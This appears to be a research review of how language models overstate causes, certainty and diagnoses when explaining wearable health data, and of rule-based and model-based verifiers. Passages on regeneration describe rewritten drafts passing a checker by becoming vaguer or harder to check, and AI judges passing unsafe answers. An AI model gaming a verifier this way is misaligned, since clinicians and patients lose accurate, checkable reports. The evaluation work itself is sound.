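Readers still want to know why something changed, and developers ask models to explain it. *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt for identifying the underlying causes of a person's sleep pattern. The model has to consider the body clock, the build-up of sleepiness during the day, being too alert to sleep, and outside factors, then grade how likely each one is. It receives only the person's age, gender and sleep data, with some insights drawn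 from those data. The prompt forbids diagnoses, but saying that someone is too alert to sleep comes close to describing insomnia.

### An audit of 14,922 explanations

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (May 2026), Zhu and colleagues measured how often such explanations go beyond the evidence. They used three datasets of sensor readings and mood ratings from American college students: StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience. They selected days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. If the values follow a bell curve, about one day in six qualifies, so ordinary variation may often be the best explanation.

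The final set contained 829 of these days from 432 students. For each, a model received data from that day and the previous two, at one of three levels of detail. The first level covered activity, sleep and mood where available. The second added signals such as phone use, calls and conversations, and the third added context such as location, deadlines or term dates.

Zhu and colleagues also compared two prompts. In the open prompt, they asked what may have contributed to the unusual day. The bounded prompt added instructions to use only the listed evidence, propose only causes the model could trace to the data, acknowledge gaps and hedge when evidence was weak. They ran every version on three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5 nano, which produced 829 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 14,922 explanations.

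Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. The overreach score is the share of questions answered "yes", so 0 means no overreach. Five groups of questions cover different kinds of overreach. The table gives the range across the three datasets for the open prompt.

| Kind of overreach | Questions | What one of the questions asks | Score |
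|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 3 | Does it treat things that occurred together as cause and effect? | 0.295 to 0.394 |
| Confidence | 3 | Does it present speculation as likely or established? | 0.232 to 0.263 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | Does it infer a mental state without direct support? | 0.167 to 0.220 |
| Missing context | 3 | Does it treat missing data as a sign that nothing happened? | 0.017 to 0.035 |
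| Timing | 4 | Does it blame a later event for an earlier one? | Almost 0 |

The score of 0.394 for causes in StudentLife is an average over three questions, so it doesn't give the share of explanations that contained an unsupported cause. If the same explanations failed all three questions, about 39 percent had a causal problem, but if the failures were spread out, every explanation could have had one.

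The low scores for timing and missing context may not carry over to other systems. Both prompts stated that the unusual day came last in the data, and both included a summary of what was missing. A model that has to work out the order of events from a month of raw timestamps has many more chances to make a mistake.

#### Better prompts and more data

The bounded prompt reduced overreach by 37 to 42 percent, while the benefit of more data varied between datasets:

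| Dataset | Open prompt, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Open prompt, all levels | Bounded prompt, all levels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.098 | 41.7% |
| GLOBEM | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.083 | 40.3% |
| CollegeExperience | 0.165 | 0.160 | 0.102 | 0.142 | 0.090 | 36.6% |

The open prompt already contained mild reminders to flag weak evidence and avoid unwarranted certainty about causes, so a prompt without them might do worse than these figures suggest. The bounded prompt also affected the models very differently, cutting GPT-5 nano's scores by about 60 percent but Qwen's by only 6 to 18 percent.

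Extra data gave GPT-5 nano more to speculate about. Its open-prompt score rose slightly from the first level to the third in all three datasets. Zhu and colleagues think the riskiest records are detailed enough to suggest an explanation but not enough to establish it, which seems right. For example, a deadline in a student's calendar makes "academic pressure" sound convincing, but doesn't show that the student was worried about the deadline.

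The improvements in GLOBEM and CollegeExperience came from the other two models, mostly from Llama, whose GLOBEM score fell from 0.123 to 0.016. Zhu and colleagues describe Llama as more conservative. Another possibility is that such a small model, given a long input, mostly repeated the figures, which would produce a good score without explaining anything.

The instructions and the scoring also conflict in places. The bounded prompt forbids the model to assert that one thing caused another unless the data contain both. This could allow a model to attribute an inactive day to a short night's sleep when both are in the record, but the scoring counts that as overreach. The prompt also recommends phrases such as "may suggest", but Zhu and colleagues point out that "may suggest stress" still overreaches if nothing in the record points to stress.

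A simpler problem appears in one of the paper's examples, where the data for a day flagged for poor sleep listed 25.67 hours of sleep and GPT-5 nano still proposed explanations. The figure came from a processed feature, so it may not have been in hours. None of the 16 questions covers impossible inputs, but an auditor with a rule that nobody sleeps more than 24 hours in a day would have stopped these explanations before anyone had to judge the proposed causes.

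#### How reliable the scores are

Two of the researchers independently scored 100 explanations and agreed on whether an explanation contained any overreach in 75 percent of cases. That is moderate agreement, since two people who each flagged 70 percent of explanations at random would agree on 58 percent. The researchers' scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, more than the bounded prompt changed the average score in any dataset.

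Random disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of explanations, so the effect of the prompt is probably real. A consistent bias in Claude's scoring would not cancel out, and Zhu and colleagues report how often the two people agreed with each other but not how often they agreed with Claude.

This is still the most relevant evidence on unsupported causes, because the data came from real people's devices. However, the models received daily summaries instead of raw readings, and every prompt asked for an explanation. A system that only describes a patient's week should state unsupported causes less often. Larger current models may also follow the bounded instructions better.

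### Five kinds of drift in menstrual-health summaries

In their menstrual-health study, Ayadi and colleagues asked models for summaries instead of explanations. A program produced the study's 500 semi-synthetic records using a model of the menstrual cycle in which phase affects sleep, phase and sleep affect heart rate, and all three help determine symptoms. The program then hid some fields to imitate different users, from people who track very little to owners of an advanced wearable.

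GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4-mini each summarized every record with three prompts, producing 4,500 summaries in total. The plain prompt was a request for a friendly summary in simple language. The second added rules to state only what the record supports, hedge when confidence is low or evidence is incomplete, suggest no diagnosis, keep important qualifiers and use a balanced tone. The third had the same rules plus plain-language definitions of medical terms. The table gives averages over the three models.

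| Measure | What it counts | Plain prompt | Rules | Rules and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness violation | Share of stated facts without support | 0.242 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Epistemic misalignment | Share of uncertain claims stated without a hedge | 0.297 | 0.263 | 0.248 |
| Diagnostic overreach | Share of summaries naming a disease absent from the record | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
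| Omission drift | Share of recorded facts left out | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.194 |
| Urgency | Tone, from 0 (reassuring) to 1 (alarming) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.186 |
| Reading difficulty | US school grade (Flesch-Kincaid) | 8.6 | 10.6 | 11.0 |

The rules reduced unsupported facts, but it is less clear that they improved hedging. The share of unhedged claims fell by about a sixth from the plain prompt to the third, while the average number of claims that needed a hedge rose from 1.17 to 2.70 per summary, so readers may have seen more unhedged claims in total.

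GPT-4o omitted less with each set of instructions, while Phi-4-mini omitted slightly more. However, the measure of omissions can also count valid paraphrases.

Diagnoses were so rare with the plain prompt that the rules could hardly reduce them further. In the audit of student data, diagnosis scores were around 0.2. The two studies differ in both task and measure. A model that has to explain a bad day is more likely to mention an illness. Ayadi and colleagues used software that recognizes disease names, which would probably miss phrases such as "you felt isolated" or "you seem unmotivated". In the student audit, Claude was told to count such phrases.

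The urgency scores have no correct value to be compared with, because Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how alarming each summary sounded, regardless of whether the record justified alarm. The simulated oxygen readings never fall below 95 percent, so the study could not test the most dangerous mistake, which is a calm summary of a night with low oxygen.

#### The cost in readability

The summaries became more than two school grades harder to read. Most of the increase came with the rules, and the definitions did not reverse it. The average number of medical terms per summary rose from about 20 to 35. Reading formulas count syllables and words per sentence, so they probably exaggerate the difficulty of explained terms. Still, patients have to read more text. For one record, GPT-4o wrote 92 words with the plain prompt, 124 with the rules, and 191 with both rules and definitions.

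The 124-word version also shows how a hedge can disguise an unsupported claim. The record contained a heart rate of 65, stable heart rate variability and a note from the user about feeling "a bit off". GPT-4o wrote that the two readings "suggest your body is maintaining balance". The study counts "suggest" as a hedge, but no field in the record measures balance, and the user's note is evidence against it.

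Ayadi and colleagues did not compare any of the five measures with clinicians' judgments. Their results are useful evidence about how instructions change a model's wording, but they don't show which summaries would be safer for patients.

### Reasoning errors in hospital cases

In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), physicians attributed 64 to 72 percent of residual hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning, not to gaps in medical knowledge. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often errors occurred. A later review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, advises caution because the figure comes from one study and dataset.

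The task was also very different from writing a sensor report. In the paper, physicians checked answers about 20 published hospital cases, which often cover months of symptoms, tests and treatment in prose. The models had to interpret laboratory results, propose diagnoses and put events in order. Having to order events naturally leads to errors of chronology, whereas the student data was already sorted by day. Because the percentage combines causal and temporal failures, it can't be compared with the separate scores for causes and timing in the student audit.

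Physicians can also compare a proposed diagnosis with the published case, but a sensor record contains no confirmed reason why someone slept badly. Even with the full case available, Kim and colleagues found limited agreement between their seven annotators about the type of hallucination, at 0.27 on a scale where 1 means identical labels. In one example, three annotators each marked a different problem in the same answer: a missing stomach operation, neglected dates of earlier visits, and findings placed at the wrong time. If experts disagree this much, a program can't be expected to reproduce a single correct judgment of an explanation.

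### What fixed rules can do

An auditor can check whether the narrative follows a policy about when to mention stress, even though it can't determine whether stress raised a patient's heart rate. This is the best argument for using rules here. Unsupported causes were the most common kind of overreach in the student audit, and more than half of the overreach remained even with the bounded prompt, so even a crude check of the finished text could remove many bad sentences.

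Consider three rules and a patient with complete heart-rate data, three hours of missing oxygen readings, no logged stress and no recorded diagnoses:

| Rule | Catches | Misses | Flags although true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a cause only if logged evidence supports it | "Heart rate rose because of stress." | "With so much on your plate, your heart rate rose." | "Heart rate rose because of the wine", if the patient drank wine but didn't log it |
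| Forbid disease names absent from the record | "You probably have sleep apnoea." | "Your breathing seems to stop again and again at night." | "You have the flu", if no doctor has recorded it yet |
| Require a hedge when data are incomplete | "Oxygen was normal all night." | "You may be pleased to hear that oxygen was normal all night." | "Nobody can tell whether oxygen was normal all night." |

#### Causes

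The first rule needs a list of possible causes, the log entries that count as evidence for each, and a time limit. For example, a sentence that blames alcohol could require an alcohol entry from the previous evening. Cheng and colleagues measured attribution error using this kind of rule, and they note that the measure reflects compliance with a policy, not biological causality.

A program that searches only for "because of" and "due to" will miss "You had a stressful week, and your heart rate rose." A stricter version flags any mention of stress that no log entry supports. It catches that sentence but also flags harmless general advice such as "Stress can raise heart rate". It still misses indirect wording such as "so much on your plate".

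If the patient drank wine but didn't log it, a sentence about the wine is true, but flagging it is still correct under the policy because the model had no evidence for it. The patient then loses a useful explanation. It is more troubling that the rule permits the model to name a logged glass of wine as the cause when the patient also had an unlogged fever.

It is often better to replace a causal claim with a comparison the auditor can compute. Suppose the patient's heart rate averaged 64 beats per minute on the 10 nights with an alcohol entry and 58 on the 30 nights without one. The auditor can then check the sentence "Your heart rate averaged 6 beats higher on nights when you logged alcohol." This doesn't prove that alcohol was responsible, since the patient may drink mostly on nights with a late bedtime, but it gives the reader a measured difference to consider.

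#### Diagnoses

Ayadi and colleagues implemented the second rule. Their software finds disease names, ignores those that the text negates and looks for the rest in the record. It produced many false alarms on "pregnancy" and "ectopic pregnancy", which the summaries mentioned when explaining fertility. Excluding both terms stopped these false alarms, but the software can no longer catch a summary that wrongly tells a user she is pregnant.

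Ignoring negated disease names creates a more dangerous gap. The rule accepts "You do not have sleep apnoea", although a few nights of wearable data can't rule out the condition any more than they can confirm it. A monitoring product should flag both the denial and the diagnosis. Even then, the rule misses unsupported claims about diseases already in the patient's record. If a patient has asthma, it accepts "Your asthma is getting worse" without any evidence that it is.

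#### Hedging and tone

For the third rule, Ayadi and colleagues treat a record as uncertain if it has a missing field or a confidence score below 0.60, then look for words such as "may", "might" or "likely" in claims about the cycle or its interpretation. The example in the table passes a simple word search because "may" applies to the patient's pleasure, not the oxygen. A program that analyses grammar could catch this, but which words count as hedges is also open to dispute. "Likely" is an accepted hedge in the menstrual-health study, but in the student audit, calling a speculative cause "likely" counts as overstated certainty.

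A rule that requires a hedge only when data are incomplete also fails for claims about causes. A complete heart-rate record contains no more evidence of stress than a patchy one, but the rule would allow an unhedged claim about stress if the record were complete. Reports should always hedge causal claims. They should state a measured average without a hedge when the data are complete, because "Your heart rate may have averaged 62" makes a solid result sound doubtful.

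Rules can control tone only where it depends on particular words. A developer could permit "normal" only when the data pass the test for universal claims, and ban "nothing to worry about" altogether. But a model can still alarm a reader by opening the report with a trivial change, and a list of words can't be used to detect that.

Paraphrases are easier to control if the writing system has to sort its statements by type. Zhu and colleagues suggest showing users what the sensors observed, what was missing, what the data weakly suggest and what nobody can conclude from them. An auditor could then apply numerical checks to the observations, reject any causal claim it recognizes among them, and compare each suggested cause with the log. The model could still put an interpretation under the wrong heading, so someone has to test how often that happens. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Ayadi and colleagues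 compared word rules with human judgments of the same sentences, so the rules' catch rate on real monitoring narratives remains unknown.

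## Model-based checks and the handling of failed claims

A fixed rule that catches "because of stress" misses "with so much on your plate". A language model can usually recognize that both phrases blame stress, and this is the main reason to use a model-based verifier alongside a deterministic auditor.

A model can also take context into account. The checking prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) treats certainty as part of a claim, so a claim counts as contradicted if it asserts a finding that the reference only raises as a possibility, or hedges one that the reference gives as definite. Suppose a doctor has recorded "possible sleep apnoea" and the narrative contains "your sleep apnoea". A word rule passes the sentence because the disease name is in the record, but a verifier with this prompt should flag it. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *When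 evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that a preset rule can check dose arithmetic, but that deciding whether a note captured what mattered in a visit takes interpretation.

Model-based checks are less repeatable, and models make the same mistakes as each other. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of pediatric advice in which AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. Given a pass-or-fail prompt, the judges passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A model's verdict is also harder to check. A clinician can redo an auditor's subtraction, but a model's explanation of its verdict is itself generated text and might be wrong.

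A small verifier with fixed weights gives more repeatable results than a chat model. In *EviGen* (2026), GPT-4o-mini altered correct reasoning steps to create five types of error, and the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to recognize them. The trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the system flags steps with low probabilities for a clinician. But what the verifier treats as an error depends on the examples GPT-4o-mini generated.

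### VeriFact

VeriFact, developed at Stanford, checks hospital summaries against a patient's earlier notes:

1. It splits the summary into propositions, which are either whole sentences or single claims.
2. It splits the notes in the same way and stores the results as facts in a searchable database.
3. For each proposition, it retrieves up to 50 facts with similar meaning or wording.
4. A language model reads the proposition and the facts, returns "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed", and gives a reason.

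In one example, the summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. VeriFact returned "Not Supported" because the notes showed that staff had intubated the patient for a procedure. A numerical rule could not have caught this error, because the check depended on a written reason for the intubation, which a heart-rate record never contains.

Very little of this process is deterministic. Fixed rules split the text into sentences and add up the verdicts. The search uses trained encoders, as Zeba and colleagues' checker does. The judging model runs with a little randomness, which the program increases whenever the output is unusable.

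The final dataset, described in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 propositions from two summaries for each of 100 patients, one by a doctor and one by a language model. Three clinicians labeled every proposition and the majority label stood. Additional clinicians settled the cases in which all three disagreed. The release also includes the facts VeriFact retrieved and its reason for each verdict, so others can at least inspect its past decisions.

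The paper's abstract compares VeriFact's best agreement with the final labels, 92.7 percent, with the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5 percent. But the first figure is for sentences and the second for single claims. These are the matching figures for the model-written summaries, in percent:

| Unit | VeriFact and the final label | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 92.7 | 84.7 |
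| Single claims | 88.8 | 88.5 |

Even this comparison favors VeriFact, because it measures the program against a majority and the clinicians against individual colleagues. When two clinicians agree and a third dissents, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. If the clinicians' figures are averages over pairs, they correspond to about 92 percent agreement with the majority for sentences and 94 percent for single claims. These percentages somewhat overstate the clinicians' performance, since each one's own vote helps form the majority. VeriFact therefore seems roughly as good as one clinician, which is impressive, but the results don't establish that it is better.

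Clinicians also agreed much less on the claims that matter most, those that at least one of them had labeled "Not Supported". For individual claims of this kind in model-written summaries, agreement was only 34 percent, about what two-to-one splits on nearly every claim would produce. Because experts seldom all agreed that a claim was unsupported, nobody can measure very precisely what share of unsupported claims a verifier catches. An auditor that checks reports against sensor data is easier to evaluate, because people can calculate whether a heart rate averaged 62.

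VeriFact also too often labeled claims "Not Supported" when clinicians labeled them "Not Addressed". For sensor data, this is the difference between contradicted and unverifiable claims, and a count of missing readings shows which applies. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims, so if it misreads an abbreviation while writing, it may misread it again while checking.

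### DOSSIER

Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues (2024), in *DOSSIER*, use a language model in a way that suits sensor data better. The model never sees the patient's readings. It receives the claim, standard codes for the medical terms in it, and the column headings of the hospital's tables, and it writes a database query. For the claim "oxygen fell below 90 percent at least three times on Tuesday", a query might look like this:

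```
SELECT * FROM oxygen
WHERE value < 90
AND time >= '2026-12-01 00:00'
AND time < '2026-12-02 00:00'
```

The model also supplies the range that would make the claim true, here three or more. The database runs the query, and the program compares the number of rows with the range. (This query counts readings, so one long fall could produce forty rows. A good query would first group neighboring readings into events.)

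| Step | Deterministic auditor | VeriFact | DOSSIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to look up | Rules, or a model whose output is stored | Trained encoders | Language model writes a query |
| Get the evidence | Fixed calculation | Trained encoders | Database runs the query |
| Reach a verdict | Fixed rule | Language model | Fixed comparison with the model's range |

Zhang and colleagues used 20 templates to generate 4,250 claims about 100 intensive-care admissions. The tables included timestamped vital signs, so this test is closer to monitoring than VeriFact's. Claude 2 was 84.2 percent accurate on claims that needed one table and no outside medical knowledge, and between 69 and 75 percent accurate on harder ones. The right answer for half the claims was "not enough information", so always giving that answer would score 50 percent. When a model reworded 500 of the claims, accuracy fell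 from 79.4 to 73.8 percent.

Claude 2 is from 2023, and current models write much better queries, but the types of error are still instructive. In a sample of 50 wrong verdicts, 34 percent came from missed medical terms and 22 percent from faulty query logic. For one claim about heart rates below 142, the query searched for rates of 142 or above, and the database ran it without raising an error.

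An empty result always produces the verdict "not enough information", so the claim "oxygen never fell below 90 percent" stays undecided even on a night with complete readings. An auditor that also checks whether any readings are missing can confirm the claim.

A stored query is easy to rerun, and a technical reviewer can inspect it. For a product with a limited range of claims, this method is probably best used during development. A model drafts one query for each type of claim, a programmer tests and corrects it, and the finished product contains only the approved queries.

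### What happened when a model corrected the errors

VeriFact and DOSSIER only return verdicts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) also measures what happens when a system acts on verdicts. It compares text with treatment guidelines rather than sensor readings, but it examines the verifier's own mistakes with unusual care.

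GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared each claim with five passages from the guidelines. If it judged that the passages refuted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, up to three times. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving passages and ran each three times, which gave 1,920 final answers.

The verifier flagged 606 claims in the first round. The researchers checked them all by hand and found 284 true hallucinations. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the verifier had been wrong to flag them. The remaining 87 followed another source or another version of a guideline. The verifier's precision was between 44.7 and 50.6 percent, depending on the retrieval method.

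After the rewriting, 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7 percent) contained a genuine error. Masimov and colleagues call this a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare 284 wrong claims before the rewriting with 32 answers containing errors after it. The final answers contained 49 wrong claims, about 83 percent fewer than before.

That count also includes only claims that the verifier still rejected at the end. To estimate what it had missed, an internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. Weighted for how the team chose the sample, the miss rate was 3.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.7 percent. At that rate, about 452 of the 14,274 claims the verifier accepted would be wrong, more than the 284 it caught, or roughly one undetected error for every four answers. The interval allows for anything from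 one in 20 to one in two, and only one reviewer judged the sample, but the full error rate is clearly higher than 1.7 percent.

A second verifier, GPT-5.4, was of limited help. It judged the 606 flagged claims and 300 accepted ones, and its agreement with the first model was moderate, at 74.2 percent (kappa 0.505). It also repeated many of the first model's mistakes, rejecting 113 of the 235 claims that the first model had wrongly flagged. Disagreement between the models was still a useful warning. Among the accepted claims in the internist's sample, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

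Results also varied a lot between runs. Only about 12 percent of the hallucinations that a retrieval method caught came up in all three of its runs. Masimov and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models. But each run started with a newly written answer, so some hallucinations may not have been present in every run, and the figure is weak evidence of how repeatable the verifier is on a fixed text.

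### Combining rules with a model

The five errors the internist found were small deviations, such as a heart-rhythm threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a program comparing numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of them. This is good evidence for checking numbers with rules even when a capable model is available.

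In the diabetes system that Shueh and colleagues built, four rule-based checks cover the risk score, laboratory values, trends and citation sources. A language model then judges whether the cited guideline passage supports each recommendation, which no simple rule could do. *VERGE* (2026), which extracts symptoms from clinical notes, explains that this step matters because a citation can be real but irrelevant to the claim.

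The rule-based checks caught all 12 errors that the team planted and raised no alarms on 12 clean cases. With so few cases, the true catch rate could be as low as 78 percent. The language model caught 16 of 20 unsupported recommendations and accepted all 20 sound ones. In three of its four misses, the model answered "uncertain", which the program counted as a pass. Sending uncertain cases to a clinician would have caught 19 of 20 but would have required more reviews. The team built the test cases by hand, so the results may not carry over to real reports. In the working system, the same model writes the recommendations and judges them.

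For monitoring narratives, it makes sense to run the deterministic checks first and give the model only what they can't handle: sentences that produced no tuple, possible causes that are worded indirectly, and reassuring statements. The model should be able to add flags but not remove them, because otherwise a persuasive sentence could lead it to overturn a correct calculation. The report should label the model's flags separately so that readers know which verdicts they can recompute.

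### What to do with a failed claim

Suppose a narrative contains "heart rate stayed above 100 for 40 minutes" and the longest such period in the data is 28 minutes. The system has five options:

| Response | What the reader gets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | No mention of the fast heart rate | A false claim becomes an omission |
| Mark it | "40 minutes", with a warning and the computed 28 | The reader overlooks the warning |
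| Replace the value | "28 minutes" | An error by the auditor enters the text |
| Regenerate the text | A new sentence | New errors, or vaguer wording |
| Send it to a clinician | Whatever the clinician decides | Delay, and a tired reviewer who approves everything |

The best way to handle a failed claim depends on why it failed. If the data contradict a number and the extraction is reliable, the program can replace the number, but it then has to check the whole sentence again. Changing 40 to 28 in "a sustained episode of 40 minutes" leaves the word "sustained", which is wrong if the product reserves it for 30 minutes or more. If a claim can't be verified, the system has no value to insert and should describe the gap, as in "oxygen readings are missing for three hours." It can usually delete a guess about causes that no log entry supports, since this removes no measurement. Anything that could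 change treatment should go to a clinician.

Shueh and colleagues mark failed claims but leave the text unchanged. Their interface shows each failed claim next to what the data support, and the doctor accepts or overrides the flag. This is a safe choice in a hospital, where a doctor reads every report. It is much less suitable for a patient at home, who can't be expected to decide which of two numbers is correct.

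#### Why regeneration is risky

A regenerated draft can pass the check either because it is correct or because it is hard to check. Regeneration still seems attractive because the reader gets a clean text and nobody has to do anything.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, 100 contain a false claim in plain numbers, and the auditor rejects 95 of these. Another 20 contain a false claim that the auditor can't parse, such as "your heart was racing for much of the evening". The system rewrites each rejected draft until it passes. If the new drafts have the same mix of errors, the final 1,000 reports contain about 5 or 6 plain false claims and 22 that the auditor can't parse. The total number of errors falls from 120 to about 28, but the share that the auditor can't parse rises from one in six to four in five.

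That calculation assumes the model receives no information about what went wrong when it writes each new draft. If the prompt includes the failed claim, the model can also avoid the flag by weakening the sentence. Masimov and colleagues found this in their rewritten answers. They grouped repeated claims into 160 cases, and in 36 of them the claim remained in a weaker form. Only eight of the 36 had been actual hallucinations. Most of the others were correct or medically defensible, so the weakening removed useful content. In another 15 cases, the verifier rejected a correct claim and the rewriting turned it into an error. Of the 49 wrong claims in the final answers, 17 (35 percent) came from the corrections.

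The same selection happens when a developer tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the fewest flags. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a checker used this way becomes part of the system it was supposed to measure. They cite a study in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI judge, but by 13.1 points according to another. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They propose that people who don't know the checker's scores compare the old and new versions on cases that weren't used to choose between them.

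When a claim fails, a product can allow one rewrite and then fall back on a template sentence. It can also reject a rewrite that contains fewer checkable claims than the first draft, and check again for omitted events. The developer should record how often first drafts fail, because the final pass rate will look excellent even if the first drafts are poor.

### When most flags are false alarms

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 claims, of which 0.7 percent are wrong. This is the error rate that Cheng and colleagues measured for numbers in sleep reports when code did the analysis. The auditor catches 90 percent of wrong claims and wrongly flags 2 percent of correct ones:

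- 70 claims are wrong, and the auditor flags 63 of them.
- 9,930 claims are correct, and the auditor flags about 199 of them.
- Of the 262 flags, 63 (24 percent) are real errors.

So three quarters of the flags are false alarms, although the auditor is right about 98 percent of correct claims. In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are wrong, *k* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct claims that the auditor flags,

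precision = *pk* / (*pk* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Change to the example | Real errors among the flags |
|---|---|
| None | 63 of 262 (24%) |
| The auditor catches every error | 70 of 269 (26%) |
| It flags 0.5 percent of correct claims instead of 2 | 63 of 113 (56%) |
| 14.9 percent of claims are wrong instead of 0.7 | 1,341 of 1,511 (89%) |

The last row uses the error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it analyzed the sleep data and wrote the report in one call. The same auditor therefore has lower precision when the writing system makes fewer errors. Once errors are rare, reducing false flags improves precision far more than catching the last few errors.

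Published precision figures can mislead for the same reason. In *CuraView* (2026), Ye, Kong and colleagues trained a verifier for discharge summaries. On a test with errors created by a program, it caught 90.9 percent of contradictions with a precision of 76.5 percent. If, say, a fifth of the test sentences contained a contradiction, the verifier wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the others. Its precision would be only about 16 percent in real notes if 1.47 percent of sentences were wrong, the rate that Asgari and colleagues found.

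Whether 24 percent precision is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A flagged claim is 34 times as likely to be wrong as the average claim, and a reviewer can find nine tenths of the errors by reading 262 claims instead of 10,000. Automatic replacement, however, could add more errors than it removes. If every false flag came from a wrong reference value, the system would correct 63 errors and create 199. If each narrative contains ten claims, a patient who sees every flag would get one in about every fourth report, and most of those flags would be false.

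### How readers respond to marks and flags

Solatorio proposes marking verified numbers and, like many others, assumes that readers will use the marks sensibly. There is little direct evidence that they do. Several studies below examine how clinicians check AI-written text, but none tested a "verified" mark on a monitoring narrative.

The closest study is *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), in which three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports with charts beside the text. They rated the drafts about as good as their own and changed an estimated 8.3 percent of the content. The charts helped them find information, but reviews took as long as before because the physicians were responsible for the result and still had to check all of it. If this holds generally, marking claims in a report saves time only when the clinician is allowed to rely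 on the marks.

Some clinicians will rely on it anyway. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who use generative AI for documentation reported checking 70 percent of the drafted content on average. Those with more trust in the tools checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. They may have left the rest unchecked out of carelessness or reasonably decided to skim the safe parts, but we can't tell which from a survey. A clinician in a workshop for *EndoExtract* (2026), a tool that extracts data from ultrasound reports, said that highlighting the supporting text made it possible to skim some sections and concentrate on the ones that needed judgment. Skimming this way works only as long as the highlighting is right.

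Wrong automated advice can be worse than none. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a system more when its output is hard to check, and explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong output. A tick beside a false sentence would probably do harm in the same way, though the size of the effect is unknown.

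In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with kidney specialists and obstetricians, clinicians became more confident when they checked the system's evidence, but their trust dropped sharply when they saw illogical details. An automated auditor whose flags are mostly false could quickly lose readers' trust, even in the flags that are right.

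The work on patients is mainly argument. Lee and Calvo (2026), in *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, warn of an "illusion of objectivity": people see sensor data as objective, so they give a sentence such as "you are stressed" more authority than it deserves. They also expect frequent alerts to cause fatigue and anxiety, and the anxiety could itself raise the heart rate that the device is measuring. They collected no user data, but the concern is plausible. A "verified" mark would add to the illusion if it covered a whole sentence when the auditor had checked only a number.

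The wording of the mark therefore matters. In Shueh and colleagues' system, the panel is headed "Verified" and stays closed when every check passes, so a doctor could easily think the whole report is correct. A label such as "Nine numbers match the watch's record; two statements were not checked" is longer but much harder to misread.

### What regulators require

Regulators have not yet settled how to treat such checks. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the paper consists largely of 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 arrived and gave competing advice.

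According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the discussion paper extends the usual demand for independent adjudicators to language models that serve as adjudicators, and raises the question of how developers should evaluate an AI agent that supervises another system. It doesn't specify what evidence a developer needs after using an AI judge's scores to choose a new version. Existing FDA guidance on planned changes to AI devices requires justified reference standards and separate test data, but sets no accuracy threshold for AI judges. Because the discussion paper covers medical devices, it may not apply to coaching apps sold as wellness products.

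Guidance on AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations, is more developed and leaves responsibility with the clinician. *Regulating the drafting fiction* compares this guidance across documents and finds that its central safeguard is verification by the clinician. Manitoba's medical regulator, for instance, requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters a patient's record. Under such a rule, a passed audit can help a doctor decide what to check, but the doctor must still approve the text.

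None of this covers a patient who brings a printout from a watch app to an appointment. Xie, Liu and Liu, in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (2026), propose that such narratives identify their platform, data sources, dates and uncertainty, and that clinics check them more thoroughly when more is at stake. They describe the proposal as untested. An auditor could supply most of these details automatically, since its checks already require the device, the period and the missing hours.
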